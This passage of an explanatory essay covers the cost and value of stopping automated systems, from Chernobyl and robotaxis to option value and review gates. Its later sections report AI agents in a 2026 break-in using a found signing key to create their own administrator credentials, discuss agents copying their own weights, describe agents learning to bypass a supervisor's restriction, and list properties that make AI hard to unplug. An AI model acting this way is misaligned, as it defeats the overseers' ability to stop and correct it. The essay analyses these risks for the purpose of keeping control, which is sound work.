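The emergency shutdown at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 probably helped destroy the reactor. Operators shut down a reactor of this type by lowering neutron-absorbing rods into the core. Each rod had a graphite section hanging beneath the absorbing part, and when the rod was fully raised, 1.25 metres of water lay below the graphite. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so when the rods started down and the graphite displaced this water, the reaction in the lower part of the core sped up. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

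*The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by the IAEA's nuclear safety advisory group, calls this effect "probably a decisive contributory factor". The group could not establish what started the power surge, but steam building up in the core as the coolant flow fell probably contributed. The shutdown was so dangerous because the operators had raised almost all the rods to their limits during a test. If enough rods had been partly inserted, their absorbing sections would have begun to slow the reaction at once.

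The operators had also blocked an automatic shutdown that would have triggered when the turbine stopped. In 1986 the advisory group wrote that this shutdown would have saved the reactor. In 1992 the group concluded that the shutdown might only have destroyed the reactor slightly sooner. A protective system can therefore have a very high stop cost that its users don't know about. Engineers had noticed the flaw at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983, and the chief designer told the other plants and promised changes, but made none before the accident.

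A robotaxi in San Francisco worsened a pedestrian's injuries by making the wrong kind of stop. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman at a crossing and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The car braked, struck her at 18.6 miles per hour and came to rest on top of her. Less than a tenth of a second later, it moved off again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

The engineering firm Exponent traced the cause in an analysis that Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator. The car's software had two main responses to a collision. It could make an emergency stop and stay put, or pull over to avoid blocking traffic. The software wrongly registered a side impact, which called for pulling over. The car was already in the outermost lane, but a map error kept it from recognising this. The woman's body was resisting the car's movement, which made the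 wheels turn at different rates, and the car stopped only after its sensors detected the difference.

The car was trying to reach what engineers call a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that this means a stable stop, which does not guarantee the least possible risk. He argues that the car should have needed permission from Cruise's remote staff before moving again. The staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over by then.

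Staying put for a minute would have done little more than block a lane, while moving with someone underneath could have killed her. Because wrongly moving is so much worse than wrongly staying put, a car that has just hit something should move only with strong evidence that it is safe. Cruise changed its software to reflect this in a recall covering 950 vehicles. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) states that with the update the car would have remained stationary.

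Staying put is a poor choice, however, when hundreds of cars do it at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, including its traffic lights. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in requests created a backlog. Cars waited in the road for a response.

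During the December power outage in San Francisco, Waymo's robotaxis stopped for at least two minutes nearly 1,600 times, according to Waymo data that city officials cited (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is probably the number of stoppages, since Waymo's whole San Francisco fleet is about 1,000 cars (Axios, 2025, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*). In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve the car. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

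Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages. One car that waits two minutes for an answer delays the drivers behind it. When hundreds wait, they block one another, tow trucks and fire engines, so the total disruption is much greater than that of one stop multiplied by the number of cars. The requests also arrive together, when the people who answer them are busiest. At a public hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to tell the city how many cars it has for each remote operator. Anyone who adds an approval gate to a large group of agents needs to know how many agents there are for each reviewer, because a power cut or a failed network connection can make every agent request approval at the same moment.

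### Stops that crews don't use

Airlines require pilots to abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, for example because the aircraft is too fast or above the correct descent path when it reaches a set height. The pilots then climb away and try again, a manoeuvre called a go-around. It usually burns some extra fuel and takes a few minutes. Yet crews go around in only about 3 percent of unstable approaches. The figures in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017) imply that about 400 of every 10,000 approaches are unstable and that crews continue about 388 of them.

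Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, surveyed pilots and airline managers to find out why crews break the rule that they must go around when an approach is unstable. Pilots didn't regard the criteria for a stable approach as realistic and had little awareness of the risks of continuing. Managers rarely followed up when crews broke the rule, and breaking it had become normal across the industry. Most unstable approaches presumably still end in an uneventful landing, which makes the rule look unnecessary to crews that ignore it.

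The pilots' view has some support. Crews reported that one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding one of the aircraft's limits, and the risk of losing control is higher during a go-around than in other phases of flight. Blajev and Curtis conclude that crews should go around only when continuing is riskier, which is the same as the stopping rule. They also found that the foundation's existing guidance may encourage go-arounds from very low-risk approaches.

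That doesn't justify a 3 percent compliance rate. The foundation's study of 16 years of accidents in which aircraft left the runway found that a go-around could have prevented 83 percent of them. Just over half of the landing accidents followed a stable approach that went wrong only at the end, so many would have happened even if every crew had followed the existing rule. Blajev and Curtis recommend criteria that pilots find credible, targets for compliance, and a follow-up without punishment whenever a crew lands from an unstable approach. They think automatic alerts could help most, since a crew busy with a difficult landing can't easily judge whether to abandon it.

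If a company's staff have to justify every halt of an agent to an annoyed manager, but nobody asks about the alarms they ignored, they will learn to let the agent run. Reviewing ignored alarms as carefully as halts would reduce that pressure.

### A stop that could not be confined to its target

The June 2026 order about foreign nationals led Anthropic to withdraw two models from everyone, which shows how much can be lost when a stop is imprecise. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with some safeguards lifted, and only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers could use it, under a programme run with the government. The order came on 12 June and, according to Perez, covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable down, according to an Axios headline that Perez cites, which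 left little time to build a way to sort users by nationality.

The order did not cover American users, but they still went without Fable for up to 19 days. The defenders lost a tool the government had helped to give them, so the stop may have weakened some of the security it was meant to protect. Nobody has published an estimate of these losses. The work of restarting included training a filter, which Anthropic did before restoring access.

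How much is lost by stopping depends on the smallest part of the system that someone can stop separately. If ten agents share one credential, cancelling it to halt one agent halts all ten. Giving each agent its own credential takes little effort in advance and could reduce the lost service by nine tenths. Anthropic found it much harder to create such divisions during an emergency.

### How to keep the stop cost low

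Dependence on a system raises its stop cost even if the system doesn't change. When a wholesaler first lets an agent take orders, its clerks can go back to taking them by phone, so stopping the agent for an hour loses very few orders. Three years later, the clerks have left and the customers no longer have the phone number, so the same stop loses nearly all of that hour's orders. The wholesaler now has a reason to keep the agent running despite a warning that would once have led the company to stop it. The problem is greater when a whole society depends on the same system.

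A fallback counteracts this by shortening the outage. Suppose the wholesaler keeps its old database ready, so that a halt in the morning closes the ordering system for one hour instead of six. The stop cost falls from $40,000 to $10,000, and the threshold falls from 25 to about 6 percent. The wholesaler can now stop the agent at the first alarm, when the probability of corruption is 8 percent and stopping still has an 80 percent chance of preventing the loss. The old database has to stay up to date, however, or switching to it will also lose orders.

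Shutting down in stages can reduce the harm a halt causes. During the power cut, Waymo eventually suspended its service, directed its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves to avoid adding to the congestion. But a staged shutdown takes longer, so it is less likely to prevent the harm it is meant to stop. For that reason, it suits a fleet that is blocking traffic better than an agent that is deleting files.

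People also need practice at stops they rarely make. By van Es's figures, a long-haul pilot can expect to reject a takeoff about once in 25 years, so pilots get nearly all their experience of it in a simulator. After the aviation industry introduced new training material in 1993, the rate of accidents and serious incidents from takeoffs rejected after V1 fell by about 25 percent. Van Es could not tell how much of the drop the training caused, because engines, tires and maintenance may have improved too.

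A company can hold a similar drill by halting its agent at a quiet hour to find out how long the fallback takes to start, which jobs the agent leaves half-finished, and whether the halt itself does any damage. The company also has to fix what the drill reveals. Nuclear engineers at Ignalina found the flaw in the shutdown rods three years before the Chernobyl accident, but Chernobyl's reactor still had the old rods when it exploded.

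## The argument for keeping irreversible actions stoppable

Keeping an action stoppable costs something even if nobody stops it. A payment that waits for approval arrives late, and someone has to spend time checking it. The argument for accepting that cost when the action is irreversible has five premises:

1. Automated systems sometimes choose the wrong action.
2. Some wrong actions do harm that nobody can undo or compensate for at an acceptable cost.
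3. Information that reveals the mistake can arrive before the point of no return.
4. Someone outside the system can use that information better than the system can.
5. The loss that a stop can be expected to prevent is greater than the stop cost, including the cost of waiting.

The conclusion is that such actions should stay open to refusal or interruption from outside until the point of no return.

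Suppose an agent is about to pay a £40,000 invoice from a supplier whose bank details have just changed. Agents sometimes accept false invoices, and once a fraudster has moved the money on, it usually can't be recovered. A phone call to the supplier could expose the fraud before the agent pays. The finance manager knows whom to call, and the call takes ten minutes. All five premises of the argument hold here, so the agent should wait for the call before paying.

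The first four premises determine the size of the saving in the fifth:

expected saving = p × L × i × r

Here p is the probability that the action is wrong, L is the loss if it is, i is the chance that information revealing the error arrives in time, and r is the chance that someone outside then stops the action. If one such invoice in fifty is false, the call exposes nine frauds in ten, and the manager always acts on what she learns, then the expected saving is 0.02 × £40,000 × 0.9 × 1 = £720. That is far more than ten minutes of her time is worth. If any factor is zero, the saving is zero. Since i × r is the chance that a stop prevents the harm, this formula is the stopping rule applied before the action begins.

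### Option value

Economists worked out the value of waiting in the 1970s. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) asked how to decide on a development that would permanently change the environment. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) recounts their example of a virgin redwood forest that the authorities could either preserve or open to logging. If they preserve it this year, they can still log it next year, when they may know more about what it is worth, but they lose that choice if they log it now. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) studied a similar choice about a ring road through public forests around Paris. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages choose the irreversible option too often, even if they don't mind risk.

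Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the formula for the simplest case. Let D be next year's benefit if the land is developed by then and F the benefit if it is still forest. Nobody knows either value today, but both will be known next year. The value of keeping the choice open is

option value = E[max(D, F)] − max(E[D], E[F])

The first term is the average result of learning the two values and then choosing the better one. The second is the result of choosing today, using only the averages. The difference has the same form as the gain from deferring in the off-switch game, and neither can be negative.

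Fisher shows that Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 theory of business investment leads to the same expression. In their model, a firm can build a factory now or wait a year to see whether the price of its product rises. The firm can't recover the cost of the factory, so by building now it gives up the chance to avoid a bad investment.

Suppose an automated system can take an irreversible action that gains 100 with probability 0.7 and loses 200 with probability 0.3. The operator can give up 5 to wait and find out which it will be.

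| Choice | If the action is good (0.7) | If the action is bad (0.3) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Act now | +100 | −200 | 10 |
| Wait, then act only if the action is good | +95 | −5 | 65 |
| Act now, if someone can reverse a bad action for 20 before it does any harm | +100 | −20 | 64 |

Acting now is better than never acting, so an operator who compared only those two choices would act now. But waiting for more information is worth 55 more than acting now. The information itself is worth 60, since it prevents a loss of 200 three times in ten.

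There is almost no reason to wait if someone can reverse the action at a small loss. If reversing it loses 20, finding out beforehand whether the action is good is worth at most 6 to the operator. But this assumes that someone always notices a bad action in time. If they notice only half of the bad actions, acting now is worth 37, and waiting is clearly better again.

The 65 already includes the option value. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stress that option value corrects analyses that ignore later learning, so adding it to an analysis that already allows for learning would count it twice.

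The gain from waiting may be small in practice, although the table makes it look large. OECD's *Quasi-option value* describes a 2002 study of forests in Costa Rica by Bulte and colleagues. Option value justified preserving more forest, but it mattered much less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how much the forest benefits the rest of the world. Few other studies have measured option value. An operator who has only a rough idea of how much harm a wrong action would do should probably improve that estimate first.

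*Metis AI* (Li, 2026) applies this economics to actions on computers, such as executing a trade or publishing a court sentence. Li argues that systems built to maximise expected value will commit too early because they treat each decision as a single calculation. This is a fair criticism of systems that leave out the option to wait, but not of expected value itself. The 65 in the table is an expected value, and a system that included waiting among its choices would calculate it too.

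### Rare errors in large numbers

The chance of a wrong action can be tiny for each action and still large for the system as a whole. If each action independently has probability p of being an irreversible error, the chance of at least one error in N actions is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With an error rate of 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one error is about 10 percent over 10,000 actions and 63 percent over 100,000. To keep that chance at 1 percent over 100,000 actions, the system would need an error rate of about 1 in 10 million.

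Errors are often not independent, because copies of the same model can make the same mistake. If errors come in batches of a thousand while the average rate stays at 1 in 100,000, the chance of any error in 100,000 actions is only about 0.1 percent, but each error comes with 999 others. Interruption helps more with batches, since someone who notices the first few errors can prevent the rest. An isolated error may leave nothing to interrupt, so the operator has to refuse the action beforehand.

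In *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, Shu and Wei (May 2026) argue that safety should not depend on systems always being correct. They are concerned with "decision-energy density", which is the number of decisions a system makes in a given time, multiplied by their average impact and by the number of places where each takes effect. AI is easy to copy, so all three can grow quickly. Even a very accurate system will then eventually cause an irreversible loss if it can do so alone.

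One proposal is that an AI system should have no authority to make irreversible decisions by itself, no direct control over critical resources such as power grids or weapons, and no ability to expand its own powers faster than a small, externally fixed rate without approval. The proposal's main theorem states that under these limits, the most powerful decision-maker will remain a human institution.

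According to the proof, the limits put a ceiling on the AI system's control, but the proof has a gap because it doesn't show that this ceiling is lower than the level of control people have. The practical point doesn't depend on the theorem. If a system can't take an irreversible action alone, its mistakes cause irreversible harm only if the outside check also fails. Suppose a system proposes one wrong action in 100,000 and a check refuses 89 percent of those. The chance of at least one irreversible error in 100,000 actions falls from 63 to about 10 percent, even though the system is no more accurate than before.

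Shu and Wei's rule is harder to apply to small irreversible actions. They define irreversible decisions as those with a large expected cost of reversal, such as launching a weapon or shutting down critical infrastructure. A single misdirected email may not qualify, but an agent that sends 100,000 emails could do serious damage one email at a time. Shu and Wei also expect organisations to weaken the limits in small steps, since each step saves time or money. They have no data on how quickly this happens and call the lack of evidence their most important limitation.

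### If everything is irreversible

Sunstein objects that every loss is irreversible in one sense. Someone who plays tennis for an afternoon instead of working never gets the afternoon back. If an oil company delays drilling for five years, nobody can use the oil during those years. If the argument covered all such losses, an agent would need approval for everything it does, including waiting.

Sunstein argues that people who worry about irreversible harm usually have one of two narrower concerns. Some want to keep their options open until they know more, which is the economists' concern. Others fear losing something unique, such as a species, that money could not replace. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, but nobody thinks it calls for a special principle, because permanence alone does not raise either concern.

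The definition of an irreversible action excludes most trivial cases, such as adding a line to a permanent log, because they need no compensation. Applying it still requires judging what people would accept as compensation. A refund may be enough if an agent deletes a rented server, but it won't make up for losing the only photographs of a customer's late mother. A hosting company can't use file size to tell these cases apart, so it would have to ask its customers in advance what they couldn't replace.

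Being irreplaceable doesn't make something infinitely valuable. Sunstein points out that people spend only a limited amount to protect an endangered species. The hosting company might reasonably delay every deletion of photographs for a month, but not for ten years.

### If no useful information will arrive

Waiting is pointless if the operator learns nothing in the meantime. In the table's example, the operator would still face a choice worth 10, but waiting would use up 5 of that, leaving 5. The OECD likewise argues, in the case of forests, that delay has no benefit if nobody can resolve the uncertainty.

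Information also has to be able to change the decision. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026) proves this for an agent that can use resources to check how badly a disruption has damaged its plan. The check is worthless if every plausible result would lead to the same choice, however uncertain the agent is. If the agent would abandon the plan whether the damage was moderate or severe, it has no reason to find out which it is. An operator who sets up a delay should therefore be able to name something that someone might learn during the delay that would lead them to cancel the action.

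Sometimes the only way to get the information is to act. Fisher and Hanemann call this dependent learning, and their example is an oil company that can't tell whether a site holds enough oil until it drills. They agree that dependent learning strengthens the case for some development, but they think it is less common than critics suppose. People can usually study what a forest is worth without cutting it down. The amount of action needed also matters, since a few exploratory wells may settle the question without a whole oil field.

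An operator can do something similar with a small trial. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, treats a limited pilot as a third choice beside committing and waiting. Suppose an agent is going to merge duplicate records for 50,000 customers, and the merges can't be undone. The company could first let it merge the records of 50 customers, then ask them whether anything is wrong. If the agent has misunderstood the task, the damage is limited to those customers' records.

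*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies how fast to expand beyond a trial. In the model, a firm scales up a technology that it can't scale back. Both scaling up and the passage of time reveal more about the dangers. The firm gains more from success, or suffers less from harm, than society does. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the policy with the best guaranteed result is a cap on how far the firm may scale up in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. If the firm goes slower than the cap, it does so because it might learn something that would make it stop, and society benefits from that caution too.

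The result assumes that the regulator can observe and enforce the scale. A company can easily do both with its own agent, by letting it merge 50 records on the first day and 500 on the second. Trials and caps do not help with a single action that cannot be divided, such as one large payment, or with harm that takes longer to appear than the company is prepared to wait.

Information can also arrive in time and be ignored because people have already invested too much. Sunstein discusses a 1989 ruling by Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, on a US law that requires agencies to study environmental effects before they act. Breyer reasoned that letting a project begin without the study risks harm, because officials are less likely to abandon a nearly finished project than a new one. For the same reason, someone reviewing an agent's work should see the plan at the start. A reviewer who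 first sees the work after nine of ten steps may be very reluctant to refuse the last one, even if they still can.

### If the reviewer is worse than the system

People outside a system don't necessarily judge better than it does. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared the model GPT-5-mini with more than 420 people on questions about general knowledge, long documents and deception. On the questions used to test ways of combining their answers, the model was right 68.9 percent of the time and the people's majority answer was right 49.9 percent of the time. Using people's answers only where the model was less confident raised accuracy to just 69.3 percent. The model was wrong and the people right on only 8.9 percent of questions.

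Reviewers can also make a system's results worse. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people to judge whether written statements were true, with help from what participants were told was an AI lie detector. The detector was right 89 percent of the time for some participants and 54 percent for others. The participants' changes either worsened its performance or made no difference. They departed from its judgments most when its stated confidence was high, especially if it had labelled a statement a lie. They may have been reluctant to accuse someone of lying, so the result might not apply to reviewing a database command.

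A reviewer who is less accurate than the model overall can still be useful if a wrong action does much more harm than a wrong refusal. Xu and colleagues' figures imply that the model was right and the people wrong on 27.9 percent of questions. If each answer were an action and any disagreement blocked it, the reviewers would block about 28 good actions and at least 9 bad ones in every hundred. That would do more harm than good if both kinds of error were equally harmful, but it would be worthwhile if a bad action did more than about three times as much harm as blocking a good one. For an irreversible action, the ratio may be far higher, because a blocked action can often go ahead later. With a stronger model, the ratio needed to make review worthwhile would rise, because people would have fewer mistakes to catch.

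How much a weak reviewer adds also depends on how often the reviewer refuses good actions. In the table's example, a reviewer who approved every good action and refused only 13.6 percent of bad ones, as Anthropic's testers did, would make waiting worth about 13, compared with 10 for acting at once. If the same reviewer also refused one good action in twenty, waiting would be worth only 9.7, and the operator would do better without the review. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* notes that an option needs a meaningful decision about whether to use it. By that standard, an approval gate where nobody refuses anything gives the operator no option.

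The outsider doesn't have to be more intelligent than the system, and often just has information the system lacks. A customer who gets a call from her bank knows whether she ordered the payment, however good the bank's software is at spotting fraud. The reviewer can also be another program, or a person with better tools. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked requests for court rulings against defendants who had not responded. They were faster and 5.3 percentage points more accurate with an AI assistant that pointed them to the relevant passages. For one class of serious errors, the improvement came from correctly rejecting more requests. The study compared them with unaided people, not with the AI alone, so it shows that reviewers can improve but not that they outperform the system.

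### If waiting does the irreversible harm

Waiting for approval can sometimes cause irreversible harm. Suppose an intruder is copying a thousand patient records a minute from a hospital's server, and the hospital's security software can disconnect it. If the software has to wait ten minutes for approval, the intruder copies another 10,000 records, and nobody can make them secret again. If the software disconnects the server at once and that turns out to be a mistake, staff can reconnect it. The software should act first, and people should review the decision afterwards.

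This is consistent with the argument as long as the operator counts doing nothing as an action. According to Sunstein, some American appeals courts once took a similar approach to environmental cases. They presumed that they should halt a project that might damage the environment, but made an exception if halting it would do irreparable damage. For instance, a court would not close a logging road if that kept crews from removing diseased trees and let the infection spread through a national forest.

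In an emergency, acting and waiting may both be irreversible. A drug that dissolves blood clots can save a stroke patient's brain, but it can kill a patient whose stroke comes from bleeding. Doctors therefore scan the brain first, but they don't wait for tests that couldn't change their decision. An automated system that recommended treatment would need the same kind of quick check. In the table's example, if the gain from a good action fell from 100 to 10 during the wait, waiting would be worth only 2, so the operator should act at once.

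Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, makes a more general objection to precaution. In its strong form, the precautionary principle requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. Sunstein argues that this version forbids every course of action, including inaction. If a government requires years of testing for new medicines, it protects people from unsafe drugs, but others die waiting for drugs that work. If it bans nuclear power, the country may burn more coal.

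His objection would defeat a rule against all irreversible actions, but this argument supports a stop only if the expected benefit outweighs the disadvantages, including whatever people lose by waiting. Arrow and Fisher made the same qualification in 1974, in a passage that Fisher and Hanemann quote, writing that the fact that an action is irreversible "does not mean that it should not be undertaken". If both acting and waiting could do permanent harm, the operator has to compare the two.

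That comparison is open to the errors Sunstein describes. People feel losses more keenly than missed gains and focus most on dangers that come easily to mind. A company that has just lost a database is likely to put an approval gate on every deletion, and may not notice the orders it loses while its agents wait. Recording the losses from each hour of waiting, and who bears them, would help. Sunstein warns that the burden of keeping an option open may fall on those least able to bear it. A bank that holds a suspicious payment for three days protects itself from a fraud claim, but the delay may leave someone waiting for their wages.

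Finality can be useful too. Sunstein notes that people sometimes benefit from giving up flexibility, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast. A seller who ships goods as soon as a payment arrives needs to know that the buyer can't cancel it. This is a reason to make clear when an action becomes irreversible and to put any delay before that point. The seller can then ship the goods a little later, once the payment is final.

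### Are the conditions necessary or sufficient?

The two conditions are that someone outside the system can stop a wrong action in time, and that someone can reverse it afterwards. Neither is necessary by itself, because an operator who can easily and reliably reverse an action has little need to stop it, and one who can reliably stop bad actions has little need for a way to reverse them.

Some automated actions are acceptable even though they can be neither stopped nor undone. Nobody can stop an airbag once a crash has triggered it, or undo the injuries it sometimes causes. Carmakers still let it fire automatically because, as with emergency braking, waiting for the driver's approval would take too long. They reduce the risk beforehand through testing and design. An operator can also accept a permanent mistake that does very little harm.

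At least one of the conditions is necessary in the narrower range of cases where the five premises hold. In such a case, an operator who provides no way to stop or reverse the action accepts an expected loss greater than the burden of preventing it. This follows almost directly from the fifth premise, so any real disagreement will be about the estimates. Two people who accept the argument can still disagree about whether an agent should need approval to delete a customer's account, because one thinks reviewers will catch most mistakes and the other thinks they will approve everything.

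Interruptibility and reversibility are not sufficient for safety, even together. At PocketOS, the deleted data was recovered, but only after people had arrived to collect their cars. A stop button is no use if people ignore it, and undoing an action can destroy someone else's work. Both conditions also help only if the operator wants to prevent the harm. A fraudster who uses an agent to empty other people's bank accounts may be able to halt it and return all the money, but he has no intention of doing either.

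## Actions that remove the ability to correct later ones

The formula for the expected saving from a stop covers one action at a time, so it understates the loss when an action also makes later mistakes harder to correct. Suppose an agent maintains a shop's product pages. If it deletes the only photograph of a vase, staff can't recover the photograph, but they can still correct everything else the agent does. Deleting the staff's administrator accounts changes no pages, but it leaves staff unable to correct any mistake the agent makes afterwards.

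Suppose the agent makes 1,000 changes a month, one in a hundred is wrong, and each wrong one costs the shop £500 unless someone reverses it in time. While staff reverse nine in ten of these, mistakes cost £500 a month. Once the deletion of their accounts locks staff out, mistakes cost £5,000 a month until somebody regains access. The lockout does little harm if the hosting company can restore the accounts in a day, but if nobody can, the extra cost continues indefinitely. A reviewer who considered only the direct damage from deleting the accounts might have approved it.

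### How people lose the ability to correct

Publishing a language model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, is the clearest case. While a company keeps the weights on its own servers, it can withdraw the model from everyone, as Anthropic did in June 2026. Once it publishes them, anyone with suitable computers can copy and run the model. If the company later discovers a dangerous ability, it can't delete other people's copies or force anyone to install a safer version. Theft has the same effect, and the company may not know who has the copies.

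Publishing a model's weights also has benefits that hosting it can't match. When Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents, it first sent the attack records to leading hosted models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), their safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't tell a defender from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, on its own servers and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. When weights are published, no provider can refuse requests from defenders or attackers. A developer who is unsure whether to publish can host the model first and keep the option of publishing later.

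An agent that copied its own weights to outside machines would create the same problem without anyone deciding to publish them. The operator would have to find every copy, because any copy left running could make more. Copying only the agent's program is less serious, because the program still has to send requests to a model, and the model's owner can stop answering them.

Access is hard to revoke when whoever holds it can create more. During the July incident, agents obtained a key that OpenAI's systems used to sign administrator credentials. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents running a different model found the key among leftover files days later and used it to make themselves new credentials. To prevent this, OpenAI would have had to replace the key, because cancelling the first agents' accounts would have left the key valid.

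When a company depends deeply on an agent, the off switch still works, but using it can cost more than the whole loss it might prevent. If the wholesaler's cost of stopping rises to $300,000 while the possible loss stays at $200,000, stopping isn't worthwhile even if the harm is certain. Unlike publication, this dependence is reversible, because the wholesaler can rehire clerks and rebuild its phone ordering. But that could take months, which is too slow when an agent can corrupt the accounts in an afternoon.

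### Han and Boyle's definition

Han and Boyle (2026), in *From Emergence to Reversibility*, offer a definition that covers these cases. They consider groups of agents that go on learning, sharing memory and repairing failures after deployment. Control survives as long as at least one authorised intervention keeps a prohibited effect rare and the required service running. Formally, the interventions that qualify are

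F = {J : Risk(J) ≤ ε and Service(J) ≥ u}

Here J is any intervention the supervisor is authorised to make and can carry out in time. Risk(J) is the worst-case probability that the prohibited effect still happens within a fixed period, allowing for the ways the agents might adapt. Service(J) is the useful work that continues. The supervisor's limits are ε, the highest acceptable risk, and u, the lowest acceptable service. All of this depends on the system's history, so F changes as the agents learn, and the supervisor loses control when F is empty.

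In one example of a delivery operation, planner agents issue routes, checkers verify them, dispatchers send out vehicles, and repair agents keep the communication links working. At first every trip needs a fresh route, so the supervisor can close a region by withholding its routes while deliveries elsewhere continue. Then the checkers learn to keep verified routes for reuse and the repair agents learn to restore failed links, which speeds up deliveries. The next time the supervisor closes a region, a checker passes an old route over a repaired link to a dispatcher, who sends vehicles into the closed region.

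No agent has broken a rule or disabled anything. The supervisor can still withhold routes, but the dispatchers no longer need them. Han and Boyle call such a restriction "operable but ineffective". The problem would not show up in the usual measures, because throughput rose and routine deliveries stayed within the rules. It would become visible only when someone tried to close a region.

The remedy is a gate at the point where vehicles leave, which accepts a trip only with a current authorisation for its region. The checkers can keep their old routes. With some invented figures, and limits of 1 percent for risk and 80 percent for service, the supervisor's choices after the agents have learned might look like this:

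| Intervention | Risk that a vehicle enters the closed region | Other deliveries that continue | Within both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold routes | 40% (0.5% before the agents learned) | 95% | No |
| Require authorisation at dispatch | 0.5% | 90% | Yes |
| Shut everything down | 0% | 0% | No |

The gate has to be working before the old restriction fails. Han and Boyle call this a control handoff, in which the supervisor tests the replacement, carries over any restriction already in force, and only then retires the old mechanism. They admit that the gate is easy to add once someone knows about the bypass, but that knowing in advance is hard. Repairs also need a check, because if the supervisor cuts a link to stop deliveries, a repair agent detects only a broken link. The agent should propose the repair and leave approval to a process that the agents can't modify.

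A supervisor can also still have control without being able to prove it. Suppose a dispatcher passes its authority to another agent and nobody logs the transfer. The gate may still stop every trip, but the supervisor can't use the records to rule out that the other agent can bypass it.

Han and Boyle propose a research programme and have not tried the definition on real agents. Their worst case also includes only the adaptations that somebody thought to list. More surprisingly, a total shutdown fails the test whenever some service is required. By this definition, a supervisor who can only shut everything down has lost control, even though doing so would still keep every vehicle out. That seems too strict for a parcel firm, which could survive a day's closure, but about right for a hospital's only supplier. Greater dependence on the service can also remove control. If customers come to need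 95 percent of deliveries instead of 80, the gate no longer qualifies, even though the agents have not changed.

### A point of no return before any takeover

Some researchers worry about losing control of AI as a whole. In *The date of AI Takeover* (2020), Kokotajlo argues that people who plan for this should focus on the day when those trying to reduce the risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. That day could come years before the one these planners imagine, when AI systems hold political power and order people about.

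He gives three examples. In one, a developer has a very capable system that is still contained, but nobody knows how to make it safe, and rivals who can't be persuaded to wait are about to release their own. In another, weaker systems have spread through the economy and earn so much money that nobody can win political support for slowing down. In the third, persuasion tools have damaged public debate so badly that governments and AI projects no longer take warnings seriously.

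As with the train driver who brakes too late for the fallen tree, the point of no return comes before any damage. But physics determines the driver's stopping distance, while two of Kokotajlo's examples depend on political will, which can return. Perez reports that in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-in, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies called for an international capacity to pace AI development. In September the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed a proposal for embedded evaluators and coordinated checks. These statements set no enforceable limits, but they suggest that a visible failure can restore an option that commercial pressure seemed to have ruled out.

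Kokotajlo concedes that influence might fade over several years, and that the decline may already have begun. In that case there is no single date to find, and people would do better to track which interventions still work, as Han and Boyle's definition requires.

### What makes a system hard to unplug

Officials at Britain's foreign ministry asked Oliver Sourbut whether people could simply unplug an AI system that became too dangerous. His answer, *Can't we just unplug it?*, lists six properties, any one of which might be enough to prevent a shutdown, physically or politically. It sets aside whether the system would have a reason to resist.

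| Property | How it hinders a stop | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | The system gains influence before anyone can react | Building cautiously; faster shutdowns help only a little |
| Imperceptibility | People don't notice its power or the harm it is heading for | Better tools for inspecting models |
| Robustness | It has no single point of failure, so people must find and stop every part | Unclear |
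| Dependence | Stopping it damages other things people value | Plans to limit that damage |
| Defence | It can use weapons, hacking, persuasion or the law against a stop | Better security and fewer weapons to seize |
| Expansion | It copies itself or grows, often gaining the other properties too | Protecting the computers it could spread to |

An agent can become hard to stop without a survival drive, because developers deliberately build in some of the properties that make it so. Customers want a service that is fast and survives a power cut, and a company competing for market share benefits when customers come to rely on its service.

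Sourbut expects dependence to cause trouble first, including emotional dependence on AI friends and partners. Dependence also makes it less clear who "we" refers to in the officials' question. If a government wants to stop a system that a million people rely on for their livelihoods, those people have a reason to oppose the shutdown. The government may then be unable to stop the system even if it has the legal power and technical means.

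### The case that such losses are gradual and repairable

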